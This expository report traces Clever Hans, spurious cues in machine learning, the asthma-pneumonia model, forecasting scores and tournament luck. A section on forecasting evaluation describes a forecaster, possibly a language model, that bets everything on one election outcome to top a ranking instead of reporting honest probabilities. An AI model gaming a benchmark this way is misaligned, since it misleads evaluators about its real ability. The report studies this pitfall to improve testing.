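# Correct Predictions Made for the Wrong Reasons: Spurious Cues in Machine Learning, Forecasting and AI Self-Prediction

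## Clever Hans and the basic terms

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping with a forefoot. Thousands of people had watched him by the autumn of 1904, and most of his answers were right. By the end of that year, psychologists had shown that he could not count and got his answers by watching his questioner's head. His name is now a common label for correct answers that don't come from understanding the question, and researchers apply it to computer models as well as animals. A record of correct answers can look the same whether the answerer worked them out, guessed, or picked them up from somewhere else.

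Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who had spent four years teaching the horse with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. He rewarded right answers with bread and carrots and charged no admission. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), describes what visitors to the courtyard saw. When asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, Hans tapped 9 and then 10. When asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He worked out calendar dates, spelled the German word for a parasol using a table that assigned each letter a pair of numbers, and indicated which note to remove from a chord to make it sound pleasant. Experienced educators judged him to be at about the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child.

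Hans answered other people even when von Osten was away, which counted against the obvious suspicion of a circus trick. Schillings, a zoologist and African traveller, came to the courtyard as a sceptic in July 1904 and was soon getting correct answers himself. Many people decided that Schillings was a deceiver too, but some reputable scientists took his side and said they believed the horse could think.

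In September thirteen men examined the horse, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who headed the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin. They watched different parts of von Osten's body, one man the eyes, another the right hand, and saw nothing that could serve as a signal. Their report of 12 September ruled out tricks, meaning deliberate help from the questioner, and unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". It left open how Hans got his answers and recommended a serious investigation, but many people wrongly took it to mean that a scientific commission had certified that the horse could think. Stumpf thought that some unfamiliar kind of unintentional sign might be at work, perhaps a faint whisper through the nose.

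### Pfungst's experiments

Pfungst, one of Stumpf's co-workers, ran that investigation between 13 October and 29 November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. He began by varying only whether the questioner knew the answer.

To test reading, Pfungst showed Hans number cards that nobody else could see, and then cards that the questioner could see as well. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated the problem when both men knew the answer.

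| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word in a row | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | all | none |

In one run von Osten asked the questions himself. When Hans was shown an 8 that von Osten could not see, he tapped 14 times, but he tapped 8 times when von Osten could see the number. With a 4, Hans tapped 8 times when it was hidden from von Osten and 4 times when it was visible to him. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on Hans being tired or out of sorts that day.

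Next, Pfungst used large blinders to limit what Hans could see. The questioner asked for a number first from outside the horse's field of view and then from inside it. Hans got 2 of 35 trials right (6%) with the questioner out of sight, and 89% of 56 trials right with the questioner in sight. Pfungst counted another 11 trials separately because Hans had strained and torn at his lines to see the questioner, and nobody could be sure whether he had caught a glimpse. Hans wore the blinders in every trial, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. The trials with the questioner hidden served as a control, a comparison case that lacks the suspected cause.

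Counting the doubtful trials separately made a large difference. With an earlier pair of blinders that was too small, it was doubtful in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans could see the questioner. He got 72% of those trials right. Combining them with the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner would have suggested that he could answer correctly about half the time without any visual help, as several observers had concluded.

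The sign was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking for a number, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and his head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes the cue to the questioners' facial expressions, but Hans could also answer a questioner who had turned his back. The questioners did not know they were making these movements, and Pfungst had made them himself before he knew of them. Later, in the laboratory, he played the horse's role and tapped with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre.

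Once he knew the sign, he could use it to make Hans give wrong answers. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 and did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

### Why these tests could settle the matter

Either Hans worked out the answers, or something in the people around him gave them away. At an ordinary exhibition, both explanations predict the correct number of taps, because the questioner almost always knew the answer, so another thousand correct answers would not have shown which explanation was right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a paper about explanations of what goes on inside AI systems, also notes that Hans's correct answers confirmed that the output was right but left open how he had arrived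 at it.

Pfungst designed tests in which the two explanations lead to different answers. If the horse is given 3 and 4 to add and nobody present knows the sum, a horse that can add will still tap 7, while a horse that relies on a cue will tap an arbitrary number. If the questioner jerks his head at the 14th tap, the horse that can add will still stop at 7, while the horse that relies on the cue will stop at 14. The second test is more informative because the suspected cue leads to a particular wrong answer that the other explanation gives no reason to expect, whereas a simple failure can have many causes.

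Von Osten explained the failures by saying that the sensitive horse noticed when a questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him. This is hard to refute using only the trials with unknown answers, because it would also lead us to expect failure exactly when the questioner does not know the answer. But it does not explain the failures in the blinder trials, where the questioner did know. Von Osten found another explanation for those, then forbade further experiments and continued to exhibit the horse.

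Pfungst concluded that when a test uses questions the questioner cannot answer, nobody else present should know the answer either. The September commission had tried some questions of this kind. Schillings gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten then came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans mostly tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst suspected, but could not prove, that some bystanders still had that number in mind and that the horse was responding to one of them. In Pfungst's own calendar tests, Hans got 4 dates out of 14 right although the questioner did not know them. The horse's keeper was standing by and, by his own testimony, knew those four. On more distant dates, Pfungst wrote, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost".

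Animal researchers still take precautions of this kind. *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance* used a spatial learning test in which the person who rewarded the horse did not know in advance when the correct side would switch. For the first 6 of the 16 horses, an experienced animal trainer also watched the other experimenters' posture and gaze for unintended cues.

### Terms

This report uses the same terms for horses, people and computer programs. A *predictor* is any person, animal, model or system that gives an answer, or a probability, about something it has not been told. A *hit* is a prediction that turns out correct, or a probability that scores well, whatever produced it, so Hans's 29 correct sums were all hits. A *cue* is any feature of the input or the situation on which the predictor's output depends. Hans's cue was the questioner's head, whereas a horse that could read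 would have used the figure on the card.

An automatic procedure trains a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit a collection of examples, called *training data*. Developers then measure the model on *test data*, examples that they kept out of training. The two sets often come from the same source and share its quirks, so a model can do well on the test data by relying on one of those quirks. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright mark on the photographs, and compares the case with Clever Hans.

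A *language model* is a model whose basic training is to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Such models can answer questions and estimate the probability of a future event. A model's *training cutoff* is the latest date its training data cover, according to its maker. If an election took place before the cutoff, the result may well have been in the training data.

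A *probability forecast* states how likely an event is, for example a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since a 70% chance of rain leaves room for a dry day. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a way to grade such forecasts, now called the *Brier score*. In its most common form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

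The score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects an average score of 0.21 if they say 70% (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), and 0.25, which is worse, if they say 90%.

A forecaster has good *calibration* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one case from another. For example, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated.

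A hit can come from valid reasoning, luck, a spurious cue or leakage. A pupil reasons validly when she adds 2/5 and 1/2 by putting them over a common denominator and gets 9/10. Hans was lucky when he got one right in 20 tests on musical notes with a questioner who did not know the answers. That note's number was 3, which he tended to tap on all sorts of occasions. A *spurious cue* is, roughly, a cue that goes with the right answer in the test but not reliably in the situations the predictor is meant for, like the copyright mark on the horse photographs. *Leakage* occurs when information about the answer reaches a predictor that is not supposed to have it, as when a language model "forecasts" an election whose result was in its training data.

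These sources can overlap. The jerk of the questioner's head was a spurious cue, because it coincided with the right answer only when the questioner knew that answer. It was also how the answer leaked to the horse.

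## When a cue counts as spurious

The jerk of a questioner's head is an easy case, because a head movement has nothing to do with fractions. Other cues are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about what makes one spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and recorded why correlations were called spurious in each. The most common reason, found in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. The other reasons were that the cue was irrelevant to the task (36%), that relying on it did harm (28%), and that a person would not use it (18%). Some papers are counted under more than one reason. Only 12 papers (4%) used the statistical definition, which is about causes.

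### Three definitions

Under the *causal* definition, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third factor causes both variables. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) traces this usage to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon. Taken strictly, the definition would allow a predictor to use only the causes of the outcome, so a doctor could not diagnose an illness from its symptoms. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, therefore reserves the term "non-causal" for features that neither cause the thing in the picture nor result from it. A milder version of the definition also accepts cues that share a stable cause with the outcome.

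Under the *invariance* definition, a cue C is invariant if P(Y | C), the probability of outcome Y given the cue, is the same in every setting where people will use the predictor, and spurious otherwise. Causal links can fail this test, although many researchers expect them to pass because a mechanism should keep working when its surroundings change. For example, rain makes a pitch wet and a wet pitch gets a match cancelled, but rain no longer predicts cancellations once an official starts calling matches off for other reasons.

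Under the *intended-task* definition, a cue is spurious if the designer did not mean the predictor to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the most formal version. It defines a correlation as spurious when it links the outcome to an input feature that isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a *shortcut* when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's example is a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. The lake in the background is a spurious cue if the designer wants the model to look at the bird, but it is relevant if the designer wants birds sorted by habitat, in which case the bird's own features are spurious.

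The survey also classifies spurious correlations by their source. Water birds spend more time on water, so their correlation with lakes is *world-induced* and would remain in a more carefully collected set of photographs. If only the water-bird photographs carried a photographer's signature, the correlation between signature and label would be *sampling-induced*, because it would come from how the data were gathered. In the causal sense, a *confounder* is a common cause. A bird's build is the confounder here because it affects both where the bird lives and which label it gets. Many machine-learning papers use the word for the lake instead, which the survey recommends calling a shortcut.

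Another survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. If every water bird in a dataset, and no other bird, were photographed in front of a lake, the lake would always predict the label, but a model that relied on it would still be using the wrong cue.

Later work has not settled on the intended-task definition. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite the survey and also want to unify the field's scattered terminology, but they describe the common goal as making models rely on causally relevant features. Bell and Wang note that papers seldom explain what makes a feature relevant, which weakens any definition based on relevance. Their example is a photograph of an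 angler holding a tench, from the image collection ImageNet. The photograph is labelled "tench", and only the fish counts as relevant because the list of possible labels has no entry for anglers.

### The barometer

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. Holding the needle up would not prevent the storm. Under the strict causal definition, the needle is therefore a spurious cue, even though barometers are built to forecast storms and do it well. Bell and Wang describe a natural case with the same structure. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from moonlight.

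Under the milder causal definition and the other two, a barometer is not a spurious cue as long as it hangs on a wall. It is less reliable when carried on a walk. Near sea level, carrying it 100 metres uphill lowers its reading by about 12 hectopascals, a drop that would suggest bad weather coming if the barometer were still on the wall. The physics has not changed, but the reading now also varies with altitude, which has nothing to do with storms.

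Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the strict definition on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of people. For each task, they identified the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, for instance, they classed education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the training domain and in a new one. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes also improved accuracy in new domains.

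Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the non-causal features in these datasets happened to be stable. They looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps and found that many non-causal features kept nearly the same link with the outcome from one domain to the next. Several supposedly causal features did not, which suggests that they were misclassified or that unmeasured causes were at work. To show when causal features do win, they generated artificial data from the equation

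y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s sets the strength and direction of their link with the outcome. In training, s was 1. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better. When s became −1, the model with only x did better.

The equation also shows how much the link has to weaken before the non-causal features do harm. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1, and v is the variance of b·r. With plenty of training data, the model that uses everything has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²v in the test, and the model that uses only x has 1 + s²v. These are equal at s = ½, so the non-causal features are worth using until their link with the outcome has lost half its strength. A cue can therefore be worth keeping even if its link with the outcome varies somewhat,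 and we can't tell how much the link will vary just from knowing that the cue isn't a cause.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. If a hospital had followed the rule and treated asthmatics as outpatients, they would have missed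 the intensive care that lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The researchers still decided not to try the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

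Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients. It had the highest AUC of the methods they compared, 0.857, and it also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who the researchers suspected were also getting earlier or more aggressive care.

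All three definitions have trouble with this case. Asthma affects the outcome in two ways, since it makes pneumonia more dangerous but also prompts doctors to treat the patient more aggressively, and in the records the second effect outweighed the first. A designer wouldn't want the model to ignore asthma, because any doctor would ask about it. The model used a relevant feature in the wrong direction, treating asthma as a sign of lower risk. Researchers could test the model in twenty other hospitals and find the same link between asthma and survival in all of them, if those hospitals also rushed asthmatics into intensive care. The link would break only when a hospital began to act on the predictions. The invariance definition can therefore handle the case only if the settings it considers include those created by using the model.

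The same cue in the same model can be spurious for one use and sound for another. The asthma pattern helps an insurer predict how many patients will die given the care they actually get. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Features people cannot see

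An *adversarial example* is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that such images exist because classifiers rely on real patterns that are easy to disturb.

They define these patterns for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is *robustly useful* if that average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

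The researchers wanted to know how much these features can predict on their own. They took ordinary photographs, picked a new label for each, and altered each image very slightly until an existing classifier gave it the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained new classifiers on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

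| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would get about 10% right. The last row is the most informative. If every dog in training is labeled "cat", a classifier that relies on what people can see will call dogs cats in the test and score badly. These classifiers did much better, so they must have learned from something in the images that people can't see.

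The result shows that some patterns invisible to people predict the label in new photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the account by Ilyas and colleagues, describes these patterns as noise-like and meaningless to humans. The result does not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some exploit blind spots in one particular trained model and use no such patterns.

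The fact that people don't use these patterns is a weak reason to call them spurious. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because of limits in human sight or thinking, and raises the question of whether we would use them if we could recognise them. Developers also want some systems, such as those that read medical scans, to do better than people, which may require cues that people don't use. An invisible pattern that keeps predicting the label is a good cue for sorting holiday photographs, but a bad one for checking faces at a border, where somebody may alter the image on purpose and reverse the pattern's link with the answer.

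### The argument that accuracy is enough

Looking for spurious cues can seem unnecessary, since developers already measure accuracy on test data. If the test examples resemble those the predictor will be used on, and accuracy is what users want, then test accuracy is enough and it does not matter how the predictor gets its answers.

This view has much in its favor. It gives the right result for the barometer on the wall and for the insurer, and Nastl and Hardt's results on 16 tasks show that people can lose accuracy by discarding cues just because they are not causes.

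The premise about resemblance fails most often. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright mark did well as long as its test photographs also carried the mark. Delzer and Bender note that such a high score can persist until somebody uses the model elsewhere. The premise also fails for the border check, because a test on ordinary photographs includes nobody who is trying to fool the system.

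In the asthma case, testing on held-out patients fails in a way that more data of the same kind can't fix. The hospital needs to know what would happen to asthmatics if it sent them home, but its records are mostly about asthmatics who got intensive care. Even with ten times as many held-out patients, chosen at random, the dangerous model could still score better than a repaired one. Caruana points out that models score higher on the test for learning such patterns.

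Even when the test resembles use, average accuracy may not be what users want. Much online abuse is aimed at minorities, so words like "gay" and "lesbian" have a real and stable correlation with abuse. As Bell and Wang explain, a filter that relies on this correlation will penalise harmless posts that mention those groups, though its overall accuracy may still be high. A defender of the argument can reply that developers would expose the problem by measuring accuracy separately for such posts, but someone has to suspect the cue before they know to run that test. Clever Hans is another example. Visitors asked him for the factors of 28 to find out whether a horse could think, and his accuracy could not settle that.

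So the argument works when new cases come from the same source as the test cases, nobody tampers with the inputs, acting on the predictions does not change what the cue means, and users care only about average accuracy. The barometer on the wall meets these conditions. Because its owner also knows what moves the needle, they can predict that it will mislead on a hill. Someone who knew only its record at home would have no reason to expect that.

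### Knowledge and nearby situations

Philosophers have a similar problem in defining knowledge. On a traditional view, to know something is to believe it, to be right, and to have good reason for the belief. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gave counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but it seems wrong to say that he knew. Similarly, a forecaster might have good reasons to predict that a government will fall over its budget in a particular week, and be right about the week even though the government falls over an unrelated scandal.

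Alvin Goldman, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This view, called *reliabilism*, is close to the argument from accuracy, because it allows a person's belief to be justified even if they can't explain how they formed it. But it is hard to say which process produced a belief and under which conditions to measure that process's success. By watching the questioner, Hans usually answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer and usually incorrectly otherwise, so the reliability of this method depends on how many trials of each kind we count.

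In Goldman's best-known example, from *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), a man called Henry is driving through the countryside when he sees a barn and correctly believes that it is one. But the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and Henry happened to look at a real one. Goldman thought that Henry did not know it was a barn, though some philosophers disagree. The example is awkward for the causal definition of a spurious cue, because a real barn caused what Henry saw, yet he would have been misled if he had looked at one of the fronts instead.

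Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, among others, developed the idea that knowledge has to be *safe*, which roughly means that the person could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief in that way. The test is whether the same method still gives the right answer in situations close to the actual one. Henry's method fails this test in his district but would pass it in an ordinary one. Safety is useful for judging predictors because it shifts attention from their correct predictions to the cases they might easily meet next. The idea leaves open how close a situation has to be. Philosophers can rely on judgement for that, but anyone testing a predictor has to choose actual cases.

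### A definition relative to use

A cue is spurious for a given use if it is linked to the right answer in the test but not reliably in the situations the use will involve, including any that arise because people act on the predictions. The link has to change enough to matter. In the equation from Machlanski and colleagues, for example, the non-causal features would still be worth keeping if s dropped from 1 to 0.8.

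On this definition, the reason a cue predicts an outcome is evidence about whether the cue is spurious. If we know that asthmatics survived because they received intensive care, we can infer that asthma would stop predicting survival if that care were withdrawn. The designer's intentions matter because they help determine what the predictions will be used for, but a designer can be wrong about which features will work for that use.

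Someone has to specify the use before a cue can be called spurious, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. Specifying "every possible situation" would make every cue spurious, because any correlation fails in some possible situation. "Realistic conditions" is too vague. A model trained on photographs from one city may keep its accuracy in another city but lose it on another continent, so whether a cue counts as spurious can depend on which of those places the conditions include. Bell and Wang cite a proposal to have both developers and intended users, whose interests differ, set the tests.

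The way a model is used can also change. A hospital might buy a pneumonia model to estimate its costs, and a few years later let staff use the same scores to decide who gets a bed. The asthma cue would then become spurious, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

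## Telling skill from luck

A predictor that relies on a spurious cue will keep being right as long as the cue accompanies the correct answer, while a lucky streak is less likely to last. Hans could hardly have got 29 sums out of 31 right by chance, so his success needed another explanation even before Pfungst found one. A long enough test can rule out luck, but it can't distinguish valid reasoning from a spurious cue or a leak.

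A correct prediction can be lucky in two ways. The predictor may have relied only on things unrelated to the outcome, as when Hans tapped 3 out of habit and the answer happened to be 3. Or a forecaster may gamble by stating more confidence than they have, and turn out to be right. Suppose someone believes that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning but says 95%, and the candidate wins. Their Brier score is 0.0025, whereas an honest forecast would have scored 0.16. They may have known a lot about the election, but their score improved because they exaggerated their confidence and the candidate happened to win.

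### What one outcome can tell us

If an event doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 60% chance, though people often say the forecaster was wrong. Suppose a rival gave it a 50% chance, and we found the two forecasts equally credible beforehand. The event had a 40% chance of not happening if the first forecaster was right, and a 50% chance if the rival was, so we should now put 44% on the first and 56% on the rival. If the event had happened, we should have put 55% on the first.

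A single outcome can be strong evidence against a forecast close to 0 or 1. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens, the outcome was 50 times as likely under the second forecast.

Most election forecasts are much less confident than that, and US presidential elections come only every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that there is too little data to judge these forecasts by their results. Counting each state as a separate test helps less than the number of states suggests, because states tend to swing together.

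### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that every event in a test has a true chance of 0.6. One forecaster always says 0.6 and another always says 0.5. When an event happens, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.25, so the first is ahead by 0.09. When it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.36 and the second still scores 0.25, so the first is behind by 0.11. The first forecaster's average lead is

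0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01.

The lead on a single question varies much more than that. Its standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.098. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average lead, called its *standard error*, is 0.098/√n. Researchers often want a difference of at least two standard errors before they credit it to something other than luck. The expected lead of 0.01 reaches that point when

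n = (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 384.

With 100 questions, the forecaster who knows the true chance fails to finish ahead about 18% of the time. With 384 questions, that forecaster's measured lead has about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 775 questions.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reaches similar figures for events with a true chance of 0.5. Over 100 questions, a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true chance. Over 400 questions, this falls to 2%. Nobody knows the true chances in practice, so MacKay gives a rule for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by about 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. MacKay won a World Cup forecasting contest at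 the University of York in 2010 by a margin of 0.002 over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and says the win was probably luck.

### When one event settles many questions

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where they are not. Suppose a tester asks a system to answer as if it were September 2024 and forecast political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the November 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate the probability of each event under each possible winner, then average the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A forecaster that only wants to rank first has a better chance if it picks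 one winner and answers every question as if that result were certain.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If it came up heads, a second coin will land heads two-thirds of the time, and if tails, only one-third of the time. Three forecasters must predict every toss of the second coin in advance. Their *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better. The table gives the expected score per toss.

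| Chance of heads the forecaster always states | Second coin favours heads | Second coin favours tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster, who says 1/2, has the best average score but almost never wins, because one gambler or the other has always guessed the hidden coin correctly. Over 100 tosses, the honest forecaster finishes first about 4% of the time and each gambler about 48%. The Brier score would rank the three in the same order.

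Adding more tosses doesn't solve the problem. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones for estimating an average, and this number never exceeds 1/r. In the toy model r is 1/9, so even a million tosses of the second coin are worth no more than nine independent questions.

Some people have used this strategy deliberately. *Who predicted 2022* by Scott Alexander (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 events in 2022. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought the other entrants were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He gave more extreme answers on those questions than he would have given to each one separately, because for him "last place was no worse than second". He thought he would have done much worse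 than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded. He won partly through good judgement about Russia and partly through a gamble, and we can't tell from his score how much each contributed. The entrant in eighth place also admitted to being overconfident on purpose.

Gambling on an answer can improve a forecaster's ranking in a short test, even when the questions are independent. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament with five numerical questions and 30 other entrants. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly, and 16.2% of the time by distorting one answer. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful entrants were skilled forecasters who chose 0% or 100% at random for the question they thought closest to 50%. Honest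 forecasters with the same skill did worse than unskilled forecasters who got lucky.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest asking many more questions, or awarding prizes by a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets, so that entrants gain from improving their expected score. Neither solution would fully work for a test in which one election determines most of the answers.

### The best of many

Luck can decide who wins a forecasting tournament even when no contestant gambles on purpose. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In one-to-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. For example, a contestant with a typical error of 5 points beat one with a typical error of 10 points 77% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most likely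 to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestant never won.

This happens because the most accurate contestants all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Contestants with errors of about 10 points differ more from one another, and a few happen to err in the direction of what actually occurs. The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect forecasters. When Aldous gave even the best contestants an error of 15 points, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though still by less than one might expect. Aldous also notes that real forecasters, who read much the same evidence, tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the simulated errors were independent.

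Choosing the top scorer also makes its ability look greater than it is. Suppose 20 systems forecast 100 tosses of a fair coin, each picking 0.4 or 0.6 at random as the probability of heads on every toss. In the long run each would have a Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always forecasting 0.5. Yet the best of the 20 will typically score about 0.24 on these 100 tosses. A developer who tries 20 versions of a forecasting system and publishes only the best result overstates that version's ability in the same way, even if every version reports the probabilities it actually estimates.

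Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies it in rankings of language models, using repeated resampling to correct the scores and show how uncertain the ranking is. But resampling questions from a single period can't correct for a lucky bet on an election, because the same candidate wins in every resample.

Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. The date the system forecasts from must also change between periods, so that the outcome of the 2024 election, for instance, is unknown in only one of them. In the toy model with many tosses, a gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period. Over three periods, each with its own hidden coin, the gambler has to guess all three coins correctly to finish ahead, which happens one time in eight. Over ten periods, the gambler needs at least eight correct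 guesses, which happens about 5% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, some gamblers will still finish ahead, so the fairest estimate of a winner's skill comes from a further period that wasn't used to choose the winner.

Some forecasters pass this kind of test. Aldous quotes research finding that "superforecasters", selected for their high scores in a forecasting tournament, stayed accurate over hundreds of questions for two years in a row. In Alexander's contest, the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models bet consistently on one hidden event, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent with each other.

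### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Even when people know the odds, they tend to judge a decision by its result, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician's decision to operate got an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

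Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. Students rated the decisions from −30 to 30. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of winning $300. Students rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

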